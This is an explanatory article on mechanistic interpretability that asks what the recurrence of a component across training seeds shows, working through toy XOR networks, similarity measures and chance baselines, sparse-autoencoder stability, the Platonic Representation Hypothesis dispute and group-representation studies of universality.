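# What convergence across training runs does and does not prove about mechanisms in neural networks

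## What is inferred when the same component appears in many training runs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network works, but its developers don't know how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by looking for the parts that produce a given behaviour.

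Researchers can check such a finding by training the network again from different random weights. If fifty networks trained this way all contain the same component, it looks less like an accident. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most analyses look at only one model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who do retrain tend to treat agreement between runs as a sign that the component is real. But "real" can refer to several claims, and agreement supports some of them much better than others.

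### What a new seed changes

Take a task small enough to write out. A network receives two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. Two hidden neurons, sitting between the inputs and the output, are enough to compute it. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. With "relu" as the usual name for that last step, here are two networks that solve the task:

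- Network A has the neurons relu(x + y) and relu(x + y − 1). Its output is the first minus twice the second.
- Network B has the neurons relu(x − y) and relu(y − x). Its output is their sum.

| Inputs (x, y) | A: neurons | A: output | B: neurons | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

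Network A counts how many of its two inputs are on and corrects the count when both are on. Network B has one neuron for each of the two cases where only one input is on. Both networks give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs alone.

A training run takes a network from its starting weights to its final ones. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A new seed changes only those choices. The data (the four input pairs), the architecture (two hidden neurons), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights after each error) and the task stay the same. One seed might lead to network A and another to network B.

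Some differences between runs are trivial. If the two neurons of network A trade places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much this complicates comparison between language models trained from different seeds. Every report that the same component recurs therefore relies on some standard of sameness other than position.

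The second neuron of network A responds when x and y are both on. Researchers call this property of the input a feature, but they also use the word for the neuron itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain the confusion using a distinction that philosophers routinely draw between a representation's content and its vehicle, the internal part that carries the content. Using "feature" for the property and "component" for the part is safer, because two networks can represent the same property in quite different parts. In large networks, the part is often a direction (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activities) rather than a single neuron.

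Components linked to carry out a task form a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a way to describe a mechanism, meaning the organised parts and interactions that causally produce a behaviour.

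Researchers test whether a component causally affects the output by intervening, which means deliberately changing the component and observing the result. Setting the second neuron of network A to zero changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three answers correct. So the neuron causally affects that network's output, and it handles the case (1, 1).

### The universality hypothesis

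The systematic comparison of separately trained networks goes back to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). Li and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture and data but different starting weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. The researchers then paired each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. They concluded that networks share a core of features, but that some rarer features appear in one network and have no single-neuron counterpart in the other.

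Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three bolder claims, which they labelled speculative, in *Zoom In*, an essay from a team at OpenAI. The first two were that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular orientation, which they showed in four vision models with different architectures.

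They acknowledged that this settled little and called their own evidence anecdotal. They also noted that the correlations in earlier work could come from different features that respond to the same images, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies often would. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it on each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. The hypothesis also left open what counts as "analogous", and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) still criticizes it for lacking an operational specification.

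In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share underlying principles, or one family of algorithms, while the particular features and circuits vary somewhat arbitrarily between networks. Their experiments on small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups supported the weak version over the strong. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of the field. They find that recurring patterns across models support weak universality, but that the evidence for strong universality relies on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

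A third idea, multiple realizability, comes from the philosophy of mind. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) defines it for cognitive science as the actual or possible realization of one cognitive kind by more than one relevantly different physical realizer. For example, humans remember using the hippocampus, and bees using structures called mushroom bodies. Hilary Putnam used the idea in 1967 to argue that a mental state such as pain cannot be identical to one type of brain state. In neural networks, it is the possibility that different mechanisms carry out the same function or algorithm. Networks A and B, for example, are two realizations of XOR.

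Weak universality is compatible with multiple realizability, although the first emphasises what networks share and the second how they differ. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use the example of chess, which people can play on a wooden board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Every game follows the same rules, and no physical property makes something a pawn. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, combine the two ideas in a method for testing whether two models share one algorithmic interpretation. Their test of equivalence assumes that a single interpretation has many possible implementations.

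Multiple realizability is compatible with strong universality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes realizability, which concerns what is possible, from realization, which concerns actual cases. Networks A and B show that two solutions are possible, since anyone can write down their weights, but training may not reach both. An architecture and training procedure might have an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and this bias might lead every run to A. Strong universality would then hold for that procedure even though the task has a second solution, and only training runs that reached different solutions would refute it.

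### From recurrence to reality

Researchers seldom write out the inference from recurrence to reality in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers train several networks from different seeds and keep the data, architecture, optimiser and task fixed.
2. By a stated standard of sameness, the same component appears in all or nearly all of these networks.
3. The seeds are independent of one another, so an accident of one seed would be unlikely to show up in the other runs.
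4. The best explanation of the agreement is that the component belongs to the way such networks solve the task.
5. Therefore the component is real.

Bali and colleagues consider circuits that do not reappear. If a model trained on medical data contains a circuit that seems to explain a disease, they warn that the circuit may be entirely spurious and have no bearing on the biology unless it reappears when researchers retrain the model from other seeds.

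Premises 1 to 3 make luck an unlikely explanation, as replication usually does. Premise 4 is much less secure, because the runs share not only the task but also the data, the architecture, the optimiser and usually the method of analysis, and any of these could produce the agreement. Premise 1 also involves a choice about what to explain. Biderman and colleagues point out that a comparison across seeds treats the details specific to one seed as "noise to be averaged over", and nothing about the networks requires researchers to treat them that way.

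The conclusion is the vaguest line of all. "Real" could mean any of these:

- (a) The component is no artefact of the analysis. It is there in the network, whatever tool the researcher used to find it.
- (b) The component does causal work in the networks where researchers find it.
- (c) The task requires the component, so that no network could solve the task without it.
- (d) Future runs of the same training procedure will contain the component.

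Recurrence is the most direct evidence for (d), but (d) is a forecast from a sample, so the sample size matters a good deal. Bali and colleagues trained 50 networks for each of their smaller designs and five for their largest. If a component appears in 50 runs out of 50, the usual 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of future runs that lack it is about 6 percent. If it appears in five out of five, the bound is about 45 percent.

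Recurrence gives only limited support for (a), because a tool that creates a pattern in whatever it examines will create it in all fifty networks. Claim (b) is about particular networks, so testing it requires intervening on them. Claim (c) is about every possible solution, including those no run has reached, so establishing it requires a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it.

None of (b), (c) and (d) entails either of the others. Deleting the second neuron of network A breaks the network, so the neuron does causal work and (b) holds. But network B solves the same task without such a component. Its hidden neurons are both at zero when both inputs are on and also when both are off, so no component there could distinguish the two cases. Therefore (c) fails, and if some runs end at B, the forecast in (d) fails too.

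A component can also recur when the task doesn't require it. Suppose the designer forbids negative weights on the connections from the inputs. Network B is now impossible, since both of its neurons subtract. With only positive weights, no neuron can respond less to both inputs together than the sum of its responses to each alone. The output therefore has to subtract a neuron that responds more than that sum, as the second neuron of network A does. Every successful run will contain such a neuron because of the architecture. The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect in language models. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, recur much more consistently with AdamW, which shrinks the weights during training, than with plain Adam. They add that such choices may have no appreciable effect on the finished model's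 performance.

Recurrence also does not guarantee that a component contributes to a network's performance. In the group-composition networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, terms that depend on only one of the two inputs repeatedly account for much of the neurons' activity. But when they deleted those terms from their main network, its error did not change.

That leaves (c), which does not guarantee (b) or (d), although it may seem to. (d) can fail because training can get stuck before the network solves the task, and a failed run may lack whatever the task requires. (b) can fail for a particular part. Consider the even simpler task of copying one input to the output. Any solution that routes the input through hidden neurons needs one that responds to it, but a network could have two such neurons, the second with an outgoing weight of zero. A researcher who found the second would have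 found the kind of component that the task requires, but deleting it would change nothing. Bali and colleagues mention a less contrived example in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where backup circuits come into use only when the primary circuit is damaged.

### Retraining the network and rerunning the tool

A researcher can test whether a finding is stable by repeating the training or by repeating only the analysis. In the first case, they train a new network from a different seed and analyse it in the same way. In the second, they run the tool again on the same network.

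The second kind of repetition matters because many tools require choices, and some are partly random. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It therefore has its own seed, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their directions.

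Even a single set of trained weights can have incompatible explanations that all pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly, then tested every sub-network. Many different circuits reproduced the function with zero error, and for a given circuit, several assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted the activity equally well.

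When someone analyses two networks once each and gets different components, the difference could come from the networks' seeds or from the tool. A tool that returns the same component ten times on one network is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong, and the repeated result gives no information about the next training run. The control is to analyse one network several times first, then attribute to retraining only the disagreement that exceeds what the tool produces by itself.

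## When do two runs count as having learned the same thing?

Comparing two training runs by lining up their weights can fail even when one network is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered. Swapping the two neurons of network A, the XOR network that counts its inputs, leaves the function unchanged, but the outgoing weights go from 1, −2 to −2, 1. The correlation between these two lists is −1. Averaging the weights of the two versions turns both neurons into relu(x + y − 0.5) with an outgoing weight of −0.5, and the output for (1, 0) drops from 1 to −0.5.

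The neurons in a layer of 256 can be ordered in 256 factorial ways, a number with 507 digits, and every ordering gives the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating the space of those numbers and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match leaves the outputs unchanged, provided the normalisation steps are adjusted where necessary.

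Two networks' weights can still differ after these symmetries are undone. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes a search for the best alignment within each of four pairs of small transformers trained to track nested brackets. The worst-matched weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, compared with a target of 0.001, even though the two models in three of the pairs gave nearly identical outputs.

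### Four standards of sameness

Researchers therefore compare the networks' activity by showing both the same inputs and recording one layer of each. This gives two tables with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Researchers then choose which differences between the tables to ignore, and that choice determines what counts as having learned the same thing. A similarity measure is invariant to a change, such as reordering the columns, if that change cannot affect the score.

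| Standard | Differences that don't count | What full agreement establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching units | The order of the neurons | Each neuron has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs |
| Matching after rotation (Procrustes) | Order, rotations and reflections | The inputs lie at the same distances and angles from one another |
| Matching after any linear map | All of these, plus stretching and shearing | A linear readout can extract the same information from either layer |
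| Shared nearest neighbours | Anything that leaves each input's closest neighbours in place | Both networks place the same inputs closest together |

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) applied the first three standards to image-recognition networks trained from different seeds. Scores rose as the standard loosened, but linear maps did only slightly better than rotations. The runs therefore differ mostly by a rotation, with little stretching.

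They also tested whether the match depends on individual neurons. They randomly rotated one network's activity, which mixes the neurons together but preserves the geometry, and then matched units again. For a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) trained on the ImageNet photographs, the highest score in any layer fell from 0.721 to 0.581. Scores fell in almost every layer of the convolutional networks, so separate runs share some structure at the level of single neurons. The rotation made no difference in vision transformers, which suggests that their runs don't share this structure.

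The same control also shows that raw unit-matching scores can mislead. The score is still 0.58 after the original neurons are gone, so a raw score of 0.72 is mostly evidence of shared geometry, and only the drop from 0.72 to 0.58 is evidence about individual neurons.

There is a good reason for the linear standard, though it may look too generous. If a network computes its outputs by a linear step from its last hidden layer, that step can cancel any invertible linear change to the layer. The outputs stay the same, so no amount of training data favours one version over another.

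The choice of test can determine whether two runs appear to have learned the same thing. *From Plato to Aristotle* trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, with plain gradient descent. None of the 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size when compared by nearest neighbours, distances or a similarity score based on distances. But on a test that ignores differences that an invertible linear map can remove, pairs trained on 4,096 samples or more agreed reliably.

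Nearest-neighbour overlap is hard to place at the loose end of the list. Researchers compute it by finding, say, the ten inputs closest to each input in each network, then averaging the fraction that the two networks have in common. Two layers that match exactly after a rotation must share all their neighbours, since rotations preserve distances. Layers that match only after stretching may not share them all, and sharing every neighbour doesn't guarantee that a linear map connects the layers.

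Networks A and B, the two solutions to XOR, fail all four standards. A's hidden neurons have the same activity for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while B's activity differs between them. B's hidden neurons are both at zero for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but these inputs produce different activity in A. So no function, linear or otherwise, maps either network's hidden activity to the other's. The networks also have no nearest neighbours in common. For example, the input closest to (0, 0) in B is (1, 1), which is the farthest from it in A. Two networks can therefore behave identically without meeting any of the four standards.

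### What unrelated networks would score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score unrelated networks would get. Suppose a researcher takes a direction from one run and looks for its best match among 16,384 directions from another, in a 768-dimensional space. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

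The cosine between two random directions in this space varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. But the search keeps the best of 16,384 attempts. Ignoring sign, the largest of that many draws is typically about 4.15 standard deviations from zero, or about 0.15. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured the same figure for 16,384 nearly random directions they generated to test SAEs.

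A best match of 0.15 is therefore no evidence that two runs learned the same thing, while chance would almost never produce a match of 0.7. The chance baseline depends on the dimensions, though, and is about 0.4 for 512 random directions in 64 dimensions. Studies of SAEs also use different thresholds for a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses 0.7, and the strictest count in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also requires the encoder and decoder to agree on the match.

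Random directions are the wrong baseline for comparing attention heads. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that each position in a text gives to itself and to every earlier position. These weights are never negative, they sum to 1 for each position, and the first position can attend only to itself. So the patterns of any two heads are partly alike, whatever the heads have learned.

The cosine between two heads' attention patterns can fall as a text gets longer, even if both heads keep following the same rules. If one head spreads its attention evenly and another puts all of it on the first token (a word or part of a word), the cosine is 0.68 on a text of five tokens, 0.54 on ten and 0.30 on fifty. Bali and colleagues, who use this cosine to compare heads across seeds, found that agreement falls as prompts get longer, and this effect may account for part of the drop.

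### Matching directions in rotated networks

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports a case in which two reasonable standards led to opposite conclusions. Its author, Jordan McCann, studied the bracket-tracking transformers and nine public training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run. An SAE's encoder computes how active each dictionary direction is for a given activation, and its decoder adds up the active directions to rebuild that activation.

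The decoders seemed to agree almost perfectly. In the later layers of the bracket networks, at least 98 percent of the directions matched one in the other run with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.89. In the middle layers of Pythia, they averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

McCann then used the SAE from one run to reconstruct the activations of another. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average activation. It was negative everywhere inside the bracket networks and in most layers of Pythia, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. But a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, raised it to between 0.976 and 0.990 in the bracket networks and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

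A small example shows how both results can hold. In network P, every activation has the form (10 + a, b), where a is 1 for plural words and b is 1 for words in the past tense. Network Q swaps the coordinates, so its activations have the form (b, 10 + a). Both SAEs learn the same two directions, one along each axis, so their decoders match perfectly.

P's SAE subtracts the constant part (10, 0), applies a relu to the remainder, and adds the constant back. Given Q's activation (0, 11), it computes (−10, 11), then (0, 11), and outputs (10, 11), which is off by 10. Its errors on Q's other possible activations are 9 or 10. If each feature is present half the time, Q's average activation is (0.5, 10.5), and always guessing that average is off by only 0.5 on each coordinate. Swapping Q's coordinates before applying P's SAE removes the error. The decoders contain the same directions, but those directions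 don't determine which feature each one represents or what the encoder should subtract.

This example doesn't fully explain McCann's result. Swapping two axes maps the list of directions onto itself, but a random rotation doesn't, and McCann found that the rotations between Pythia runs were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. By the earlier calculation, a dictionary of 4,096 directions, eight times Pythia's 512 dimensions, would match a randomly rotated copy of itself at about 0.17, far below 0.9. So something else probably keeps the decoders similar, possibly the SAEs' starting weights. If every SAE started from the same random directions and many of those directions hardly moved, the decoders would match each other regardless of what the language models had learned. McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs shared their starting weights.

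The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In the bracket networks, McCann's SAEs explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction therefore seems to require little more than matching those two statistics. A stricter test is whether the same SAE feature is active on the same inputs in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation between runs was close to zero before rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

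The broad conclusion, that runs share much of their geometry up to a rotation, has some independent support. Kapoor and colleagues found that rotations align separately trained copies of Pythia-160m almost as well as arbitrary linear maps do. The more specific claims come from a single-author study of small models, and it would be good for another group to reproduce them.

### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

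Chance baselines are also central to a larger dispute. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The hypothesis is about different models rather than different seeds of one model, but the evidence for it comes from the same kinds of measures and has the same weaknesses.

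One of these measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), computes the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each network and compares the two sets. Its chance level depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.1 on average if their effective dimension is 100, and almost 0.5 if it is 500. For nearest-neighbour overlap with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 1 percent, however wide the networks are.

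*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a second source of inflation. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score tends to be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled one model's inputs, pairing each image with a random caption, and recomputed the highest score. They repeated this many times to get a distribution of scores for unrelated inputs. They then added the real score to this distribution, took the 95th percentile as the threshold, and rescaled the scores so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

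Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a Procrustes measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

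*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two properties. Neighbour overlap is local and also disregards exact distances, and either property could explain why it survived calibration. The researchers therefore added a global measure that also disregards exact distances. It counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. This overlap also survived calibration and generally grew with capability. When the researchers required the distances to agree as well, the trend weakened at both the local and global scales.

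*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply to both papers, disputes how global the tree measure is. The tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88 percent of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one.

The reply objects mainly to the calibration. When researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, the layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. Calibration gives the small model 0.375 and the larger one 0.25, which reverses their order. If the larger model's best score came from a pair with a threshold of 0.20, calibrating that pair alone would have given about 0.44.

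Something similar happened in three of the four families of language models that the authors examined. They measured how consistently CKA rose with model size, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Using the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best one did not change the sign of the calibrated trend in any of the four families. So the calibration itself could have removed the convergence that Gröger and colleagues found missing.

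This doesn't establish that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The paper also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend came out at −0.88, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole explanation. Preprocessing matters too, since at the middle layer of BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently turned rising trends into falling ones for both CKA and neighbour overlap. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

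Neighbour overlap remained after the calibration, but its value depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours per input, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. In a larger set, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test is finer. The overlap between runs of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly changed as the set grew.

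## Can runs share an algorithm while building it from different parts?

Similarity scores compare two networks without identifying what either one computes, so a low score can mean either that the networks solve the task in unrelated ways or that they follow the same procedure with different components. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues found a way to distinguish these cases, using tasks for which mathematicians had already listed every component that a certain kind of solution could use. They worked out how one network seemed to solve one of the tasks, then checked which of the listed components appeared in other training runs. They based their distinction between strong and weak universality on the results.

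### Clock arithmetic as rotation

On a twelve-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. With 0 in place of 12, this is addition modulo 12, where 8 + 6 = 2. The numbers 0 to 11 with this operation form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element (here 0) must leave all the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that cancels it (the inverse of 8 is 4).

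The elements of a group can be things other than numbers. In the group S5, they are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two of them means carrying out one after the other. The order can change the result, unlike when adding hours on a clock.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. On the clock, each number can stand for the rotation that takes the hour hand from 0 to that number, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. The number 8 is a rotation of 240 degrees, and 6 is a rotation of 180 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the rotation for 2.

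The hand can also move five twelfths of a circle for each hour instead of one, as mapreader4 (2024) points out in *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"*. The number 8 is then a turn of 1,200 degrees, which leaves 120 after the full turns are removed, and 6 still leaves 180. The total is 300 degrees, which is the new rotation for 2. The number of twelfths per hour is the frequency of the representation, written k.

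These representations are irreducible, meaning that nobody can break them down into smaller ones. Every finite group has a finite list of them. For addition modulo 113, the list consists of the frequencies 1 to 56, plus a trivial representation that assigns the number 1 to everything and is no use for computing. S5 has six non-trivial ones:

- The sign is a single number, +1 for rearrangements made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.
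- The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the standard-sign representation multiplies each of them by the sign.
- Two others, 5a and 5b, use 5 × 5 matrices, and the last uses 6 × 6 matrices.

### The proposed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements by an algorithm they called group composition via representations (GCR). Given two elements a and b, and a representation ρ, it has three steps:

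1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). The network's embedding, its first layer of weights, stores them.
2. Multiply the two matrices to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined element. The hidden neurons do this.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the inverse of ρ(c) and take the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The answer with the largest trace wins.

The third step works because when c is the correct answer, ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has a larger trace than any other matrix in the representation. Neel Nanda and others had already found a version of this procedure in a transformer trained to add modulo 113, and described it with sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues recognised these as the entries of rotation matrices, which let them extend the procedure to any finite group.

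For the clock, the trace in step 3 is twice the cosine of the angle left over after the cancellation. A network can use several frequencies at once and add up the results. Leaving out the factor of two, which doesn't affect the ranking, each answer c gets the score

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12) over the chosen frequencies k.

Suppose one training run (run A) ends up with frequencies 1 and 5, and another (run B) with 1 and 3. Their scores for 8 + 6 are:

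| Answer c | Run A (k = 1, 5) | Run B (k = 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| **2** | **2.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −0.87 |
| 8 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.87 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both runs give the right answer a score of 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 0 and 4 in run A, which score 1.0, and 1 and 3 in run B, which score about 0.87. The two runs follow the same three steps and differ only in the rotations they use. The second frequency is useful because frequency 1 alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.87, a margin of only 0.13.

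Frequency 1 appears in both runs, but removing it has different effects. Run A would still get the right answer from frequency 5, by the same narrow margin of 0.13. Run B would be left with frequency 3, which turns the hand a quarter circle per hour, so the answers 2, 6 and 10 would share the same rotation and tie. Exactly the same component can therefore appear in two runs and be necessary in only one.

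### The evidence from one network

Chughtai and colleagues began with a single network trained on S5. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and they trained it for 250,000 passes through 40 percent of the 14,400 possible pairs. It memorised these pairs early but only much later began to answer the rest correctly, a delay known as grokking.

The finished network seemed to use two of the six representations, the sign and the standard, which together accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in its outputs. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly enough for the 16 entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrix and the single number of the sign. Each active hidden neuron was devoted to one representation, with 119 for the standard and 7 for the sign, and the other 2 neurons were never active.

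The researchers then intervened on the network and measured its loss, a penalty that is zero when the network is fully confident in the right answers. Guessing evenly among the 120 elements would give a loss of 4.79.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Delete the sign's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| Delete the standard ρ(ab) from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Replace the hidden activity with exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.0000007 |
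| Keep only the part of the output weights that fits neither representation | 4.80 |

Deleting the standard product made the network worse than guessing. Deleting the sign's product multiplied the loss by almost 400, but only to 0.0009, which still corresponds to about 99.9 percent confidence in the right answer. The difference makes sense because the sign can only narrow 120 candidates down to 60, while the standard representation gives every rearrangement its own matrix. Replacing the hidden activity with the exact matrix entries improved the network, which suggests that the rest of what the neurons computed was mostly noise.

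The multiplication in step 2 is easy to follow for the sign. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, the network needs their product, and four neurons can supply it:

relu(s + t) + relu(−s − t) − relu(s − t) − relu(t − s) = 2st.

When the signs agree, one of the first two terms is 2 and the rest are zero. When they differ, one of the last two is 2, so the total is −2. This is XOR again, with odd and even in place of 1 and 0. Many runs used exactly four neurons to compute this, but the main network used seven.

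For the larger representations, Chughtai and colleagues could not trace the multiplication neuron by neuron. Their evidence was that ρ(ab) appeared in the hidden layer, where it accounted for 11.3 percent of the variance of the standard neurons, and that deleting it hurt performance. GCR is their interpretation of the networks, and later papers disputed it. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues object in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that GCR leaves the multiplication step as a black box. Both papers still found that the networks' weights concentrate on particular representations, so we can ask which representations each run learned without settling whether GCR correctly describes how the network uses them.

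### Which representations the runs learned

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups. Two were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118 (C113 and C118), and two were the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides (D59 and D61). The others were S5, the rearrangements of six objects (S6), and the 60 even rearrangements of five objects (A5). For each group, they trained four networks with the same architecture as the first one and four one-layer transformers, all from different seeds. They also trained the first architecture on S5 from 50 seeds.

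They counted a representation as learned if its predictions had a similarity of more than 0.005 to the network's outputs, which is a low bar. Here is what some of the transformers learned:

| Group | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| S6 | 5b | sign, 5b | sign, 5b | sign, 5b |
| A5 | 3a, 3b | 3a, 3b | 3a, 3b, 5a | standard |
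| C113 | 16, 30, 56 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 11, 12, 18 |

How much the networks agree depends heavily on the group. All eight networks trained on S6 learned 5b. These were the four transformers in the table and the four simpler networks, which learned between three and five representations each. A researcher who had studied only S6 might have concluded that the task requires 5b.

GCR gives no reason to think it does. Any representation that assigns a different matrix to every element is enough, and the standard representation of S6 does that.

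Runs 1 and 4 of the A5 transformers both solved the task with very low loss but shared no representations, so the task can't require any of the three representations they used between them.

In the simpler networks trained on C113, the four runs learned 13, 11, 15 and 10 of the 56 frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all four. Summed over the six pairs of runs, there were 14 shared frequencies. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 16 on average, so the overlap is no more than expected by chance. mapreader4 trained four more networks on C113 and also found that each used different frequencies, with little repetition, but checked only the embeddings and outputs, not the hidden layer, and ran no ablations.

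The representations were less evenly distributed across the 50 runs on S5, where the sign and standard representations were the most common. Standard-sign, 5a and 5b appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the 6 × 6 representation never appeared. Most runs learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more. The transformers generally learned fewer than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

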